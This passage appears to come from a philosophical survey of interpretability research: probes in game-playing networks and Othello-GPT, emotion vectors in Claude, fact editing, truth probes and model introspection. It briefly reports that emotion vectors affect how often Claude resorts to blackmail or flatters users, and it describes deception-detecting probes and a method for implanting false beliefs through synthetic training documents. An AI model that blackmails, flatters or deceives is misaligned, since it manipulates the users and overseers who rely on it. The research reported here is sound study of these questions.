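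McGrath and colleagues noted that their probes measure correlation, not causation. Later studies have tested whether networks use the information they represent. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) studied a version of AlphaZero that plays the board game Hex, and combined probes with tests of whether its play reflected the same concepts. In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues intervened in the network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. In positions where the best line of play ran over several moves, they altered the activations for the square where the player's second move in that line would land. This harmed the network's choice of first move much more than altering the activations for most other squares did, so the network was using information about a later move.

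*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, whereas the studies above all looked for concepts that people already had. The researchers searched for directions that distinguish the lines of play AlphaZero prefers from those it rejects. They kept directions that were uncommon in human play and that they could teach to another network by example. Four grandmasters then solved puzzles based on these directions, studied AlphaZero's solutions to similar puzzles, and tried new puzzles.

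In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to f5 to control the centre, whereas the grandmaster had retreated it to h5. After studying AlphaZero's solutions for the concept behind this puzzle, the grandmaster solved two more puzzles out of four than before. The researchers inferred that the concept was new to the player and that people can learn it. With so few players and puzzles, practice or luck could explain part of such an improvement. The design is still promising for anyone who thinks concepts are abilities, because it tests whether someone can apply the supposed concept to new positions.

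### Othello-GPT and the rules behind the moves

In Othello, players take turns placing discs on a board, and a disc changes colour when the opponent traps it in a line. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million lists of random legal moves. The lists contained only the names of squares, with no board or rules. The model learned to predict legal moves almost without error, even in games whose openings the researchers had left out of its training data.

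They then tested whether the activations encode the state of the board. Linear probes got about a fifth of the squares wrong, not much better than on an untrained network, but probes with a hidden layer got fewer than 2% wrong. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes are about 99% accurate if they predict whether a disc belongs to the player about to move instead of whether it is black or white. The first linear probes had failed because they were trained to predict colour, while the network represents discs relative to the player about to move. A disc is black if it belongs to that player and black is to move, or if it belongs to the opponent and white is to move. Working out a disc's colour from whose it is and whose turn it is is therefore an exclusive-or problem, which no linear probe can solve.

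Li and colleagues also changed the activations so that the probes classified a disc as the other colour. The model's predicted moves then fitted the altered board, with an average of 0.12 mistakes per case, compared with 2.68 without the change. This worked even for boards that could not occur in a real game. The activations therefore carry information about the board, and the model uses it to predict moves. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) uses Othello-GPT as its main illustration in arguing that language models face no special barrier to representing the world if representing means carrying information.

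Later studies cast doubt on how much Othello-GPT had learned about the game. In 2024 a group including Adam Karvonen and Can Rager reported that the model computes the state of the board using many narrow rules, each covering a few squares, and they found no general procedure for turning over discs. That year Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained models on taxi routes through Manhattan. The models nearly always proposed legal turns, but the street map implied by their answers contained streets that do not exist, and their performance fell sharply when detours forced them off their usual routes.

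In 2025 Vafa and colleagues tested more directly whether such models learn the laws behind their data. They gave trained models a little more training on new tasks whose answers depended on the supposed underlying state, such as the Othello board. A model that relies on the board should treat two games alike if they led to the same board, and differently if they didn't. Models trained on Othello instead tended to treat different boards alike if those boards allowed the same next moves.

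The team also trained a model on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted each planet's next position very accurately. But when they trained it further to predict the force on each planet, its predictions did not follow Newton's law of gravitation. The formulas that best fitted those predictions made no physical sense and differed from one sample of solar systems to another.

These results are consistent with the earlier interventions, in which altering the board changed the predicted moves. But they show that a model can use information about the board in its original task without relying on it when it learns something new. This matters if a concept is supposed to help a thinker deal with new cases. However, the models were small and trained on a single kind of data, so the tests would have to be repeated on today's large language models before anyone could draw the same conclusion about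 them.

### Emotion concepts in Claude

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) applied the whole procedure to Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's leading models at the time. They listed 171 words for emotions, such as "calm" and "desperate". For each emotion, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who feels it, 12 on each of 100 topics. The researchers averaged the activations over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions. They then removed directions along which activations also vary in neutral text, since these probably had nothing to do with emotion. This gave one vector for each emotion.

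The emotion vectors were active in situations that fit the emotion, even when the text did not name it. In one test, a user writes that he feels great after taking a painkiller and asks for help getting more. Changing one digit of the dose, from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, made the vector for "terrified" more active in the later layers, although the user expressed no fear. The change made no clear difference in the early layers.

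To test whether the model uses its emotion vectors, the researchers asked it to choose between the activities in all 4,032 ordered pairs of 64 activities. They converted the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. The model tended to prefer activities that activated the vector for "blissful" (a correlation of 0.71) and to avoid those that activated "hostile" (−0.74). The researchers then added these vectors to the activations for half of the activities. "Blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had chosen an activity half the time, it would choose it 77% of the time with "blissful" added and 15% of the time with "hostile" added. Across 35 emotions, the vectors that correlated most with preference also tended to change it most (a correlation of 0.85). The researchers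 report that the vectors also affect how often the model resorts to blackmail or flatters its user.

They also trained a probe to test whether the model keeps track of a speaker's emotion even when the speaker's words don't show it. The probe was trained to distinguish 15 emotions in invented dialogues. On dialogues held back from its training, it was right between 39% and 83% of the time, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 7% for guessing. But when they ran it on a large collection of ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little to do with emotion. The probe had probably learned to detect peculiarities of the invented dialogues, much as the "dog" probe learned to detect grass.

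*World Properties without World Models* (2026) argues that the successful probes also prove less than they seem to. It repeated the decoding tests with static word vectors, which give each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words that usually occur near it. Averaging these vectors over a text was enough to identify emotions, even on new topics. Removing every text that contained an emotion word or a synonym lowered the score by only about one point. The remaining words can still indicate the emotion, as when a story about a desperate man never uses the word "desperate" but mentions his arrest, his lost job and the wife who left him.

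This is a serious objection to the decoding evidence, but it has less force against other findings, because an average of word vectors ignores word order and cannot influence anything. In Claude's early layers, an emotion vector responded about equally to a user who felt the emotion and one who said he did not feel it. In the later layers, the response to the second user nearly disappeared. Together with the effects on preferences, this suggests that the model has something closer to a concept than to a list of associated words.

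As Sofroniew and colleagues say, none of this shows that Claude feels anything. They use "functional emotions" to mean patterns of behaviour modelled on that of people under the influence of an emotion. A state can represent fear without being fear, just as a novelist needs a concept of terror to write about a terrified character but may be calm herself. The vectors came from stories about invented characters, and they respond to whichever emotion matters at that point in the text, whether it belongs to a character, the user or the assistant. The researchers found no evidence of an emotional state that persists in the assistant's activations from one word to the next.

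The vectors affect Claude's preferences, much as emotions change what people want, so they may be more than a concept like the novelist's concept of terror. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) compares the findings with what emotions do in animals and people, and finds the evidence for emotions mixed. Fear redirects an animal's attention, speeds up its decisions and changes its motivation, whereas Claude's vectors alter its output without any such reorganisation. The vectors also seem to give each emotion a uniform neural signature, which human emotions lack. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) likewise holds that the strongest evidence is for concepts of emotion, not complete artificial emotions.

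Probes and interventions can show what information a state carries and what it does, but not whether the model feels anything, because both could be the same either way. Even if a state did everything fear does in an animal, that would not settle whether the model feels afraid, because people disagree about whether functioning like fear is enough for feeling.

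## Whether a readable state amounts to belief or knowledge

A belief about dogs requires more than a vector that represents dogs. Someone who believes that dogs have fur combines her concept of a dog with other concepts and takes the result to be true. To read a network's beliefs, a researcher would have to find states that represent whole propositions and show that the network treats those propositions as true.

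### Sixteen propositions in one set of weights

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that some networks contain no such states. They trained a small network to classify 16 propositions as true or false, such as "dogs have fur" (true) and "fish have legs" (false). They encoded each proposition as 16 ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for the property. Four hidden units processed this input, and an output unit gave a number near 1 for "true" or near 0 for "false". After training, the network classified all 16 correctly. It also classified "cats have legs" as true and "cats have scales" as false, though neither was in its training set.

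The network has 68 weights, and none of them serves just one proposition. "Dogs have fur" and "dogs have paws" each switch on eight input units and share six of them, so most of the weights used to compute one answer are also used to compute the other. Ramsey and colleagues then trained a second network on the same propositions plus "fish have eggs". Many of its weights differed from the first network's, but no particular difference corresponded to the new belief.

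Suppose a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. Either belief could lead him to conclude that the butler is lying, and we ordinarily assume there is a fact about which one he used. This assumption requires beliefs to be separate states that can have effects independently. In the network, by contrast, it makes no sense to ask whether "dogs have fur" helped to produce the answer about paws. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that if human memory works like this, people have no beliefs, just as there is no caloric, the fluid that scientists once used to explain heat.

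Ramsey and colleagues considered which features of the network might be its beliefs. The hidden units take on a distinctive pattern for each proposition, but only while the network is processing it, whereas a sleeping person still believes that kangaroos are marsupials. The network's disposition to produce the pattern lasts, but the same weights underlie all its dispositions, so none of them can act alone. They conceded that their argument would be seriously undermined if someone discovered a hidden code with a separate part for each proposition.

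Frances Egan objected in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* that a theory can fail to support common sense without showing it to be false. Quantum physics doesn't support our everyday picture of tables and chairs, but that doesn't mean there are no tables or chairs. A follower of Ryle or Dennett would add that beliefs don't have to be separate inner causes.

### Finding and changing a single fact

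Language models offer a way to look for the hidden code, because they store many thousands of facts and researchers can try to change one at a time. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, began by tracing where a model recalls a fact. They gave GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, the beginning of a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and saved its activations. They then ran it again with random noise added to the numbers for "The Space Needle", so that it usually lost the answer "Seattle". Finally, they repeated the noisy run but restored one activation from the first run:

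effect = P(Seattle | noise, one state restored) − P(Seattle | noise)

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in a middle layer, at the end of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from the feed-forward part of the layers, which processes the vector at each position in the text separately.

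Meng and colleagues treated one weight matrix in such a layer as a memory that takes a vector identifying a subject (the key) and returns a vector with facts about that subject (the value). Their editing method, ROME, changes the matrix so that it returns a new value for one key. In a made-up example, the memory has only two weights, and the value is a single number, positive for Seattle and negative for Paris. The edit is meant to change the Space Needle's stored location from Seattle to Paris.

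| Subject | Key | Original weights (2, −1) | Simple edit (−2, −1) | Edit that protects the market (−2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Needle | (1, 0) | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| Pike Place Market | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.4 | −2 | 0.4 |
| Louvre | (0, 1) | −1 | −1 | 2 |

The simple edit also moves Pike Place Market to Paris, because its key resembles the Space Needle's. The other edit changes both weights so that the changes cancel out for the market, but it moves the Louvre to Seattle. With a third weight, an edit could keep both the market and the Louvre in the right city.

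This example weakens the argument from shared weights. Both weights contribute to the answer about the market, yet an editor can change the answer about the Space Needle without changing the one about the market. Two facts can therefore function separately even when they share weights, as long as the memory has enough capacity, which in practice is limited. ROME uses statistics from ordinary text to keep the average disturbance small, but *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) notes that ROME has no explicit mechanism for preserving other facts in the same matrix.

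A successful edit also doesn't show that the fact was stored where the editor changed the weights. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, traced 652 facts in the model GPT-J and edited each at several layers. If editing replaced a stored fact, it should have worked best where tracing found the fact. At the layer ROME normally uses, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and the tracing results explained only another 0.1%.

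More recent work complicates the picture of storage. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the smallest set of layers that must process a name before the model can produce a fact, such as Angela Merkel's mother tongue. They replaced the name's activations in the other layers with those for a different person, such as Bill Gates, and checked whether the model still answered "German". Across 2,000 facts for each model, the smallest set averaged about six layers in Llama 3.1 8B and eight in Qwen3 8B, and the layers were often not consecutive. In more than 80% of cases there was also a second, longer route, though Hochman and colleagues caution that the model may use it only when someone interferes with the first.

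Other researchers still think facts are stored in fairly definite places. According to *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026), there is strong evidence that feed-forward layers are a place where models store facts. In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025), replacing the feed-forward part of a one-layer model made it output a new set of facts with over 99% accuracy. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that tracing and editing pointed to the same early-to-middle region in models that don't generate text strictly from left to right. These findings are compatible with those of Hase and Hochman. A certain kind of component may store most facts, and a region may be best on average, even if no single layer stores the fact about Merkel's mother tongue.

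### Whether an edit changes what a model believes

A person who came to believe that the Space Needle was in Paris would expect to pay for her ticket in euros. Edited models often fail to draw such conclusions. *ALOE* (2026) notes that current editing methods can disturb other facts about the same subject and miss facts that follow from the new one. Meng and colleagues had already found that their edits worked in only one direction, so an edit could add a new fact about the Space Needle without changing the model's answers about landmarks in a city. According to research reviewed in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), edits may also succeed less often with natural questions, free-form answers and repeated editing.

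Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared ways of giving a model a false belief in *Believe It or Not*. They used a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and 24 false facts, such as that cakes normally bake at 450°F rather than 350°F. One method put the false fact in the model's instructions, and another edited the model's weights with AlphaEdit, a successor to ROME. A third trained the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that took the fact for granted, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

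They then asked the models to write code for a smart oven, or to estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. Another model argued against the false fact over four rounds. The edited models did badly on all these tests. Models that had only been told the fact used it in their work but often abandoned it when challenged. The models trained on documents used the fact and defended it, unless it contradicted basic knowledge of the world. One such model had been trained on the false claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance. It used this law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to find the mistake in a passage.

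So changing one association is not enough to produce anything like a belief, and the method that works best does not involve finding where the fact is stored. This somewhat supports Ramsey and colleagues, since a robust belief seems to involve many changes. But the document method can still implant one false belief at a time, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that nothing in a network corresponds to one belief rather than another.

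### Four standards for a belief-like state

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose four standards for identifying beliefs in a model's activations. A probe might, for example, assign each statement a value between 0 and 1.

- Accuracy requires high values for true statements and low ones for false statements, on subjects the model knows about.
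- Coherence requires the values to fit together. If "Paris is in France" has a value of 0.9, "Paris is not in France" should have about 0.1.
- Uniformity requires the same kind of state to work for geography, chemistry and other subjects.
- Use requires the state to affect what the model says and does.

Neither accuracy nor coherence is enough on its own to show that a state is a belief. A state that tracked what most people say would be fairly accurate, and many structures in a network are roughly coherent. Uniformity matters because researchers most want to use a probe where they don't know the answers themselves. Herrmann and Levinstein expect real models to be only partly uniform. They also acknowledge that many accounts of belief require no inner representation, so a system could fail their standards and still have beliefs in Dennett's sense.

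### Probes for truth

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported in 2023 that a small classifier could predict from a model's activations whether a statement was true. They trained it on statements about several subjects and tested it on one they had left out. Its average accuracy was between 71% and 83%, depending on the model. The same year, Levinstein and Herrmann showed that such classifiers often did no better than guessing on statements containing "not", so they failed the standard of coherence.

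Collin Burns and colleagues had tried in 2022 to find truth without any labels. They gave a model each statement and its negation and trained a probe to minimise

(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

where p₊ and p₋ are the probe's values for the statement and its negation. The first term penalises incoherence, and the second penalises a probe that avoids the question by giving both a value of 0.5. The probe's answers were about 4 percentage points more accurate on average than those the models gave when asked directly. But truth is not the only property that fits this formula. Whatever Alice thinks of a statement, she should think the opposite of its negation. In 2023 Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues added a character's opinion to the text, and found that the probe could end up tracking that opinion instead of the truth.

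In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark collected simple statements about cities, translations and numbers, and found directions in models' activations that separated the true statements from the false ones. These directions often carried over from one subject to another, especially in larger models. Moving an activation along such a direction could make the model treat a false statement as true, or a true one as false. This gave evidence that the model used these directions, which the earlier probes had not provided.

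Lennart Bürger and colleagues explained in 2024 why probes for truth have so much trouble with negated statements. They found one direction that encodes truth in general and another that encodes it with the opposite sign when a statement is negated. In a simplified version with two units, a probe trained only on affirmative statements mixes the two directions.

| Statement | Activation | Probe (1, 1) | Probe (1, 0) |
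|---|---|---|---|
| true, affirmative | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| false, affirmative | (−1, −1) | −2 | −1 |
| true, negative | (1, −1) | 0 | 1 |
| false, negative | (−1, 1) | 0 | −1 |

The first probe works perfectly on its training data but cannot judge negative statements, while the second works for all four kinds of statement. Bürger and colleagues used this idea to reach about 94% accuracy on simple statements.

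Results since then have been mixed. In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe on simple pairs of honest and dishonest answers and tested it on more realistic cases of deception. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, it detected between 95% and 99% of the deceptive answers. The same year, Patrick Haller and colleagues found that true and false statements become harder to separate as their form becomes less like the model's training data. This counts against uniformity, since a person doesn't usually stop believing something because it is oddly worded.

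False beliefs also help test whether a probe detects truth or what the model believes. A probe that detected truth should reject the claim that cakes bake at 450°F, even in a model that Slocum and colleagues had trained to accept it. But their probes gave similar results for genuine knowledge and for many of the facts implanted by training on documents. The probes therefore seem to respond to what the model treats as true. They could distinguish genuine knowledge from implanted facts that contradicted basic knowledge, and from facts that a model had only been given in its instructions. The probes might still be detecting something slightly different from belief, such as how well a statement fits everything the model has read.

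### From concepts to propositions

A truth probe can classify only the statements a researcher gives it. It does not show which propositions a model is considering on its own, or whether the model believes them, wants them to be true or is imagining them. A list of active concepts does not show this either. "Dog", "bite" and "postman" could all be active whether a model reads that a dog bit a postman or that a postman bit a dog, and whether it is reporting the event, fearing it or writing a joke.

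The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 2025 that interpretability research should aim to read propositional attitudes, which include beliefs, desires and degrees of confidence. One long-term goal, which he called thought logging, is a system that records a model's relevant attitudes over time, with entries such as "believes that the test is still failing" or "wants the user to approve the change". Chalmers examined probes, sparse autoencoders and models' written reasoning, and found that each helps with part of this task but none completes it. For example, autoencoders yield concepts more readily than propositions, and written reasoning may misrepresent how a model reached its answer.

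A log could include only active or important attitudes, because a full list of what a model believes would have no end, like Newell's list of what a chess player knows. Chalmers's proposal also doesn't require the network to contain sentences. If the chess program's opinion about its queen is only a pattern in its play, a log could include it, but the logging system would have to infer it from many states and possible moves rather than find it in one vector.

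### Using a map and making one

Even if a log correctly recorded that a model knows the layout of a town, it would not show how the model could learn the layout of another. Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, illustrates this with two systems that have the same map of six places. The map records which of the 15 possible connections between the places exist. Both systems use the same search procedure, so they always agree on which places connect and which route is shortest. They can also find routes that nobody had thought of before.

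Both systems then receive reports about the 15 possible connections in a different town. One stores the reports as a new map, while the other keeps its old map and cannot make a new one. No question about the original town would have revealed this difference, because both systems answer all of those questions in the same way. So even perfect use of a representation does not show that a system can acquire another.

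Wu adds that a system may be able to learn from one kind of input and not another. It might correctly apply a rule stated in words to every case but be unable to work out a similar rule from examples. A system that can learn a rule may also be unable to choose informative examples for itself, or to remember the rule after a restart. Evidence for each ability has to come from a test suited to it or from an understanding of the mechanism. For example, Othello-GPT's use of the board state does not show that the trained model could learn the rules of another game.

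Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz (2026) distinguish three kinds of understanding. A model has conceptual understanding if an internal feature unites the different ways something can appear, as Claude's Golden Gate Bridge feature does. It understands the state of the world if it connects such features into facts and keeps track of changes. It has principled understanding if it uses a general procedure in place of many separate facts. Their example of this last kind is a small network that Neel Nanda and colleagues studied in 2023. It learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. After training on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, it had developed a procedure that also worked for the rest.

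Beckmann and Queloz call this understanding crystallised because the network applies a principle that it found during training. Fluid understanding would mean finding a new principle while solving a problem. Wu agrees with them on this point but asks which system deserves the credit. One approach to ARC, a set of puzzles with a new rule in each, uses a model to guide a search for a program that fits the examples, then runs that program on the new case. Wu credits any success to the whole system, including the search and the part that runs the program, not just the model.

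The system that cannot make a new map still seems to know its own town, just as people know many things they could never have discovered. But if someone tells it that a road has closed, it will keep planning routes along that road. Its map would therefore not count as a belief on Cummins's account, which requires that a system be able to revise its beliefs in light of evidence. Wu does not decide what having a concept requires. Language models fall between the two systems. They can use a correction in the current conversation without changing their weights, but they lose it afterwards unless something stores it.

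### Whether a model can report what an observer reads

People can usually say what they believe, but a model may be unable to report a state that researchers can read in it. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One route through the network estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done this, the model described carrying the one, as children are taught at school. It had presumably learned this explanation from human writing, not by observing its own processing.

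People also misreport their own thinking. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to choose the pair on the right, then said they chose it for its quality. So a system that explains itself wrongly may still have beliefs, but its explanations are weak evidence of what is going on inside it.

Later in 2025 Lindsey tested access more directly, using concept injection. He computed a vector for a word by recording a model's activations when someone asked about that word and subtracting the average for other words. He then told the model that a researcher might insert a thought, added the vector to its activations and asked whether it noticed anything. With a vector for text in capital letters, the model's reply described a thought that seemed to be about loudness or shouting. This description came before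 the vector had affected any words the model could read back, so the model had not simply inferred the answer from its own output.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength, and made no such claim in 100 trials without an injection. Weaker injections often went unnoticed, while stronger ones could make the model talk about the concept without recognising that anything was unusual. The injected vectors were artificial, so detecting them does not show that a model can report its ordinary states.

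In 2026 Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald repeated the experiment on large open models. The models detected some injections by inferring that something about the prompt was odd, and others through what seemed to be direct access to their internal states. Through this access they could tell that something had happened, but not reliably what. Their wrong guesses about the concept tended to be common, concrete things such as an apple. Access of this kind would not allow a model to read its own beliefs in the way a researcher hopes to read them.

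Many states that affect a model's behaviour may therefore never be available for it to report. In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues studied verbalizable representations, which a model can, by contrast, put into words. For knowledge of facts, being able to say what one knows may matter less than being able to use it. A person can know the way home without knowing anything about the brain state that guides her.

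### What a realist and an interpretationist would conclude

For a realist such as Fodor, a belief is an inner state with the right content and the right causal role. He could accept most of these results if he gave up the idea that each belief has one location, since the same fact could have several routes through a network. The directions that Marks and Tegmark found would encourage him, because changing them changed the model's judgement. The unreliable results on unusual statements would worry him more, since they suggest that several different states play the causal role he expected one kind of state to play.

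An interpretationist, who ascribes beliefs to make sense of behaviour, can treat the same directions as part of the mechanism behind a belief. She would not expect an edit that changes one answer to produce a belief, because she does not think a belief consists of one association. The broader tests of Slocum and colleagues are close to the ones she would want. She would say that the model trained on documents about cakes believes cakes bake at 450°F, because this explains its recipes, code and arguments.

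The model that learned the wrong law of gravity is harder for both the realist and the interpretationist to explain. It uses the law in calculations but rejects it when looking for errors. A realist could say that the model contains two conflicting beliefs and that the task determines which one is active, but would then have to find both states. An interpretationist could say that there is no simple answer to whether the model believes the law, and describe what it does in each situation. The interpretationist's answer is more cautious and also fits some human cases, such as a man who sincerely says that flying is safe but grips his seat throughout the flight.

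The realist and the interpretationist would disagree most about a model that treated a statement as true in all its outputs and actions while a truth probe classified the statement as false. The realist might suspect a hidden disbelief. The interpretationist would suspect that the probe was wrong, unless the model would act differently in some other circumstances. In practice both would look for such circumstances, by changing the state or putting the model under pressure. If the state made no difference to anything the model would do, the realist would also have to stop calling it a belief, because on the realist's own account a belief must affect behaviour.
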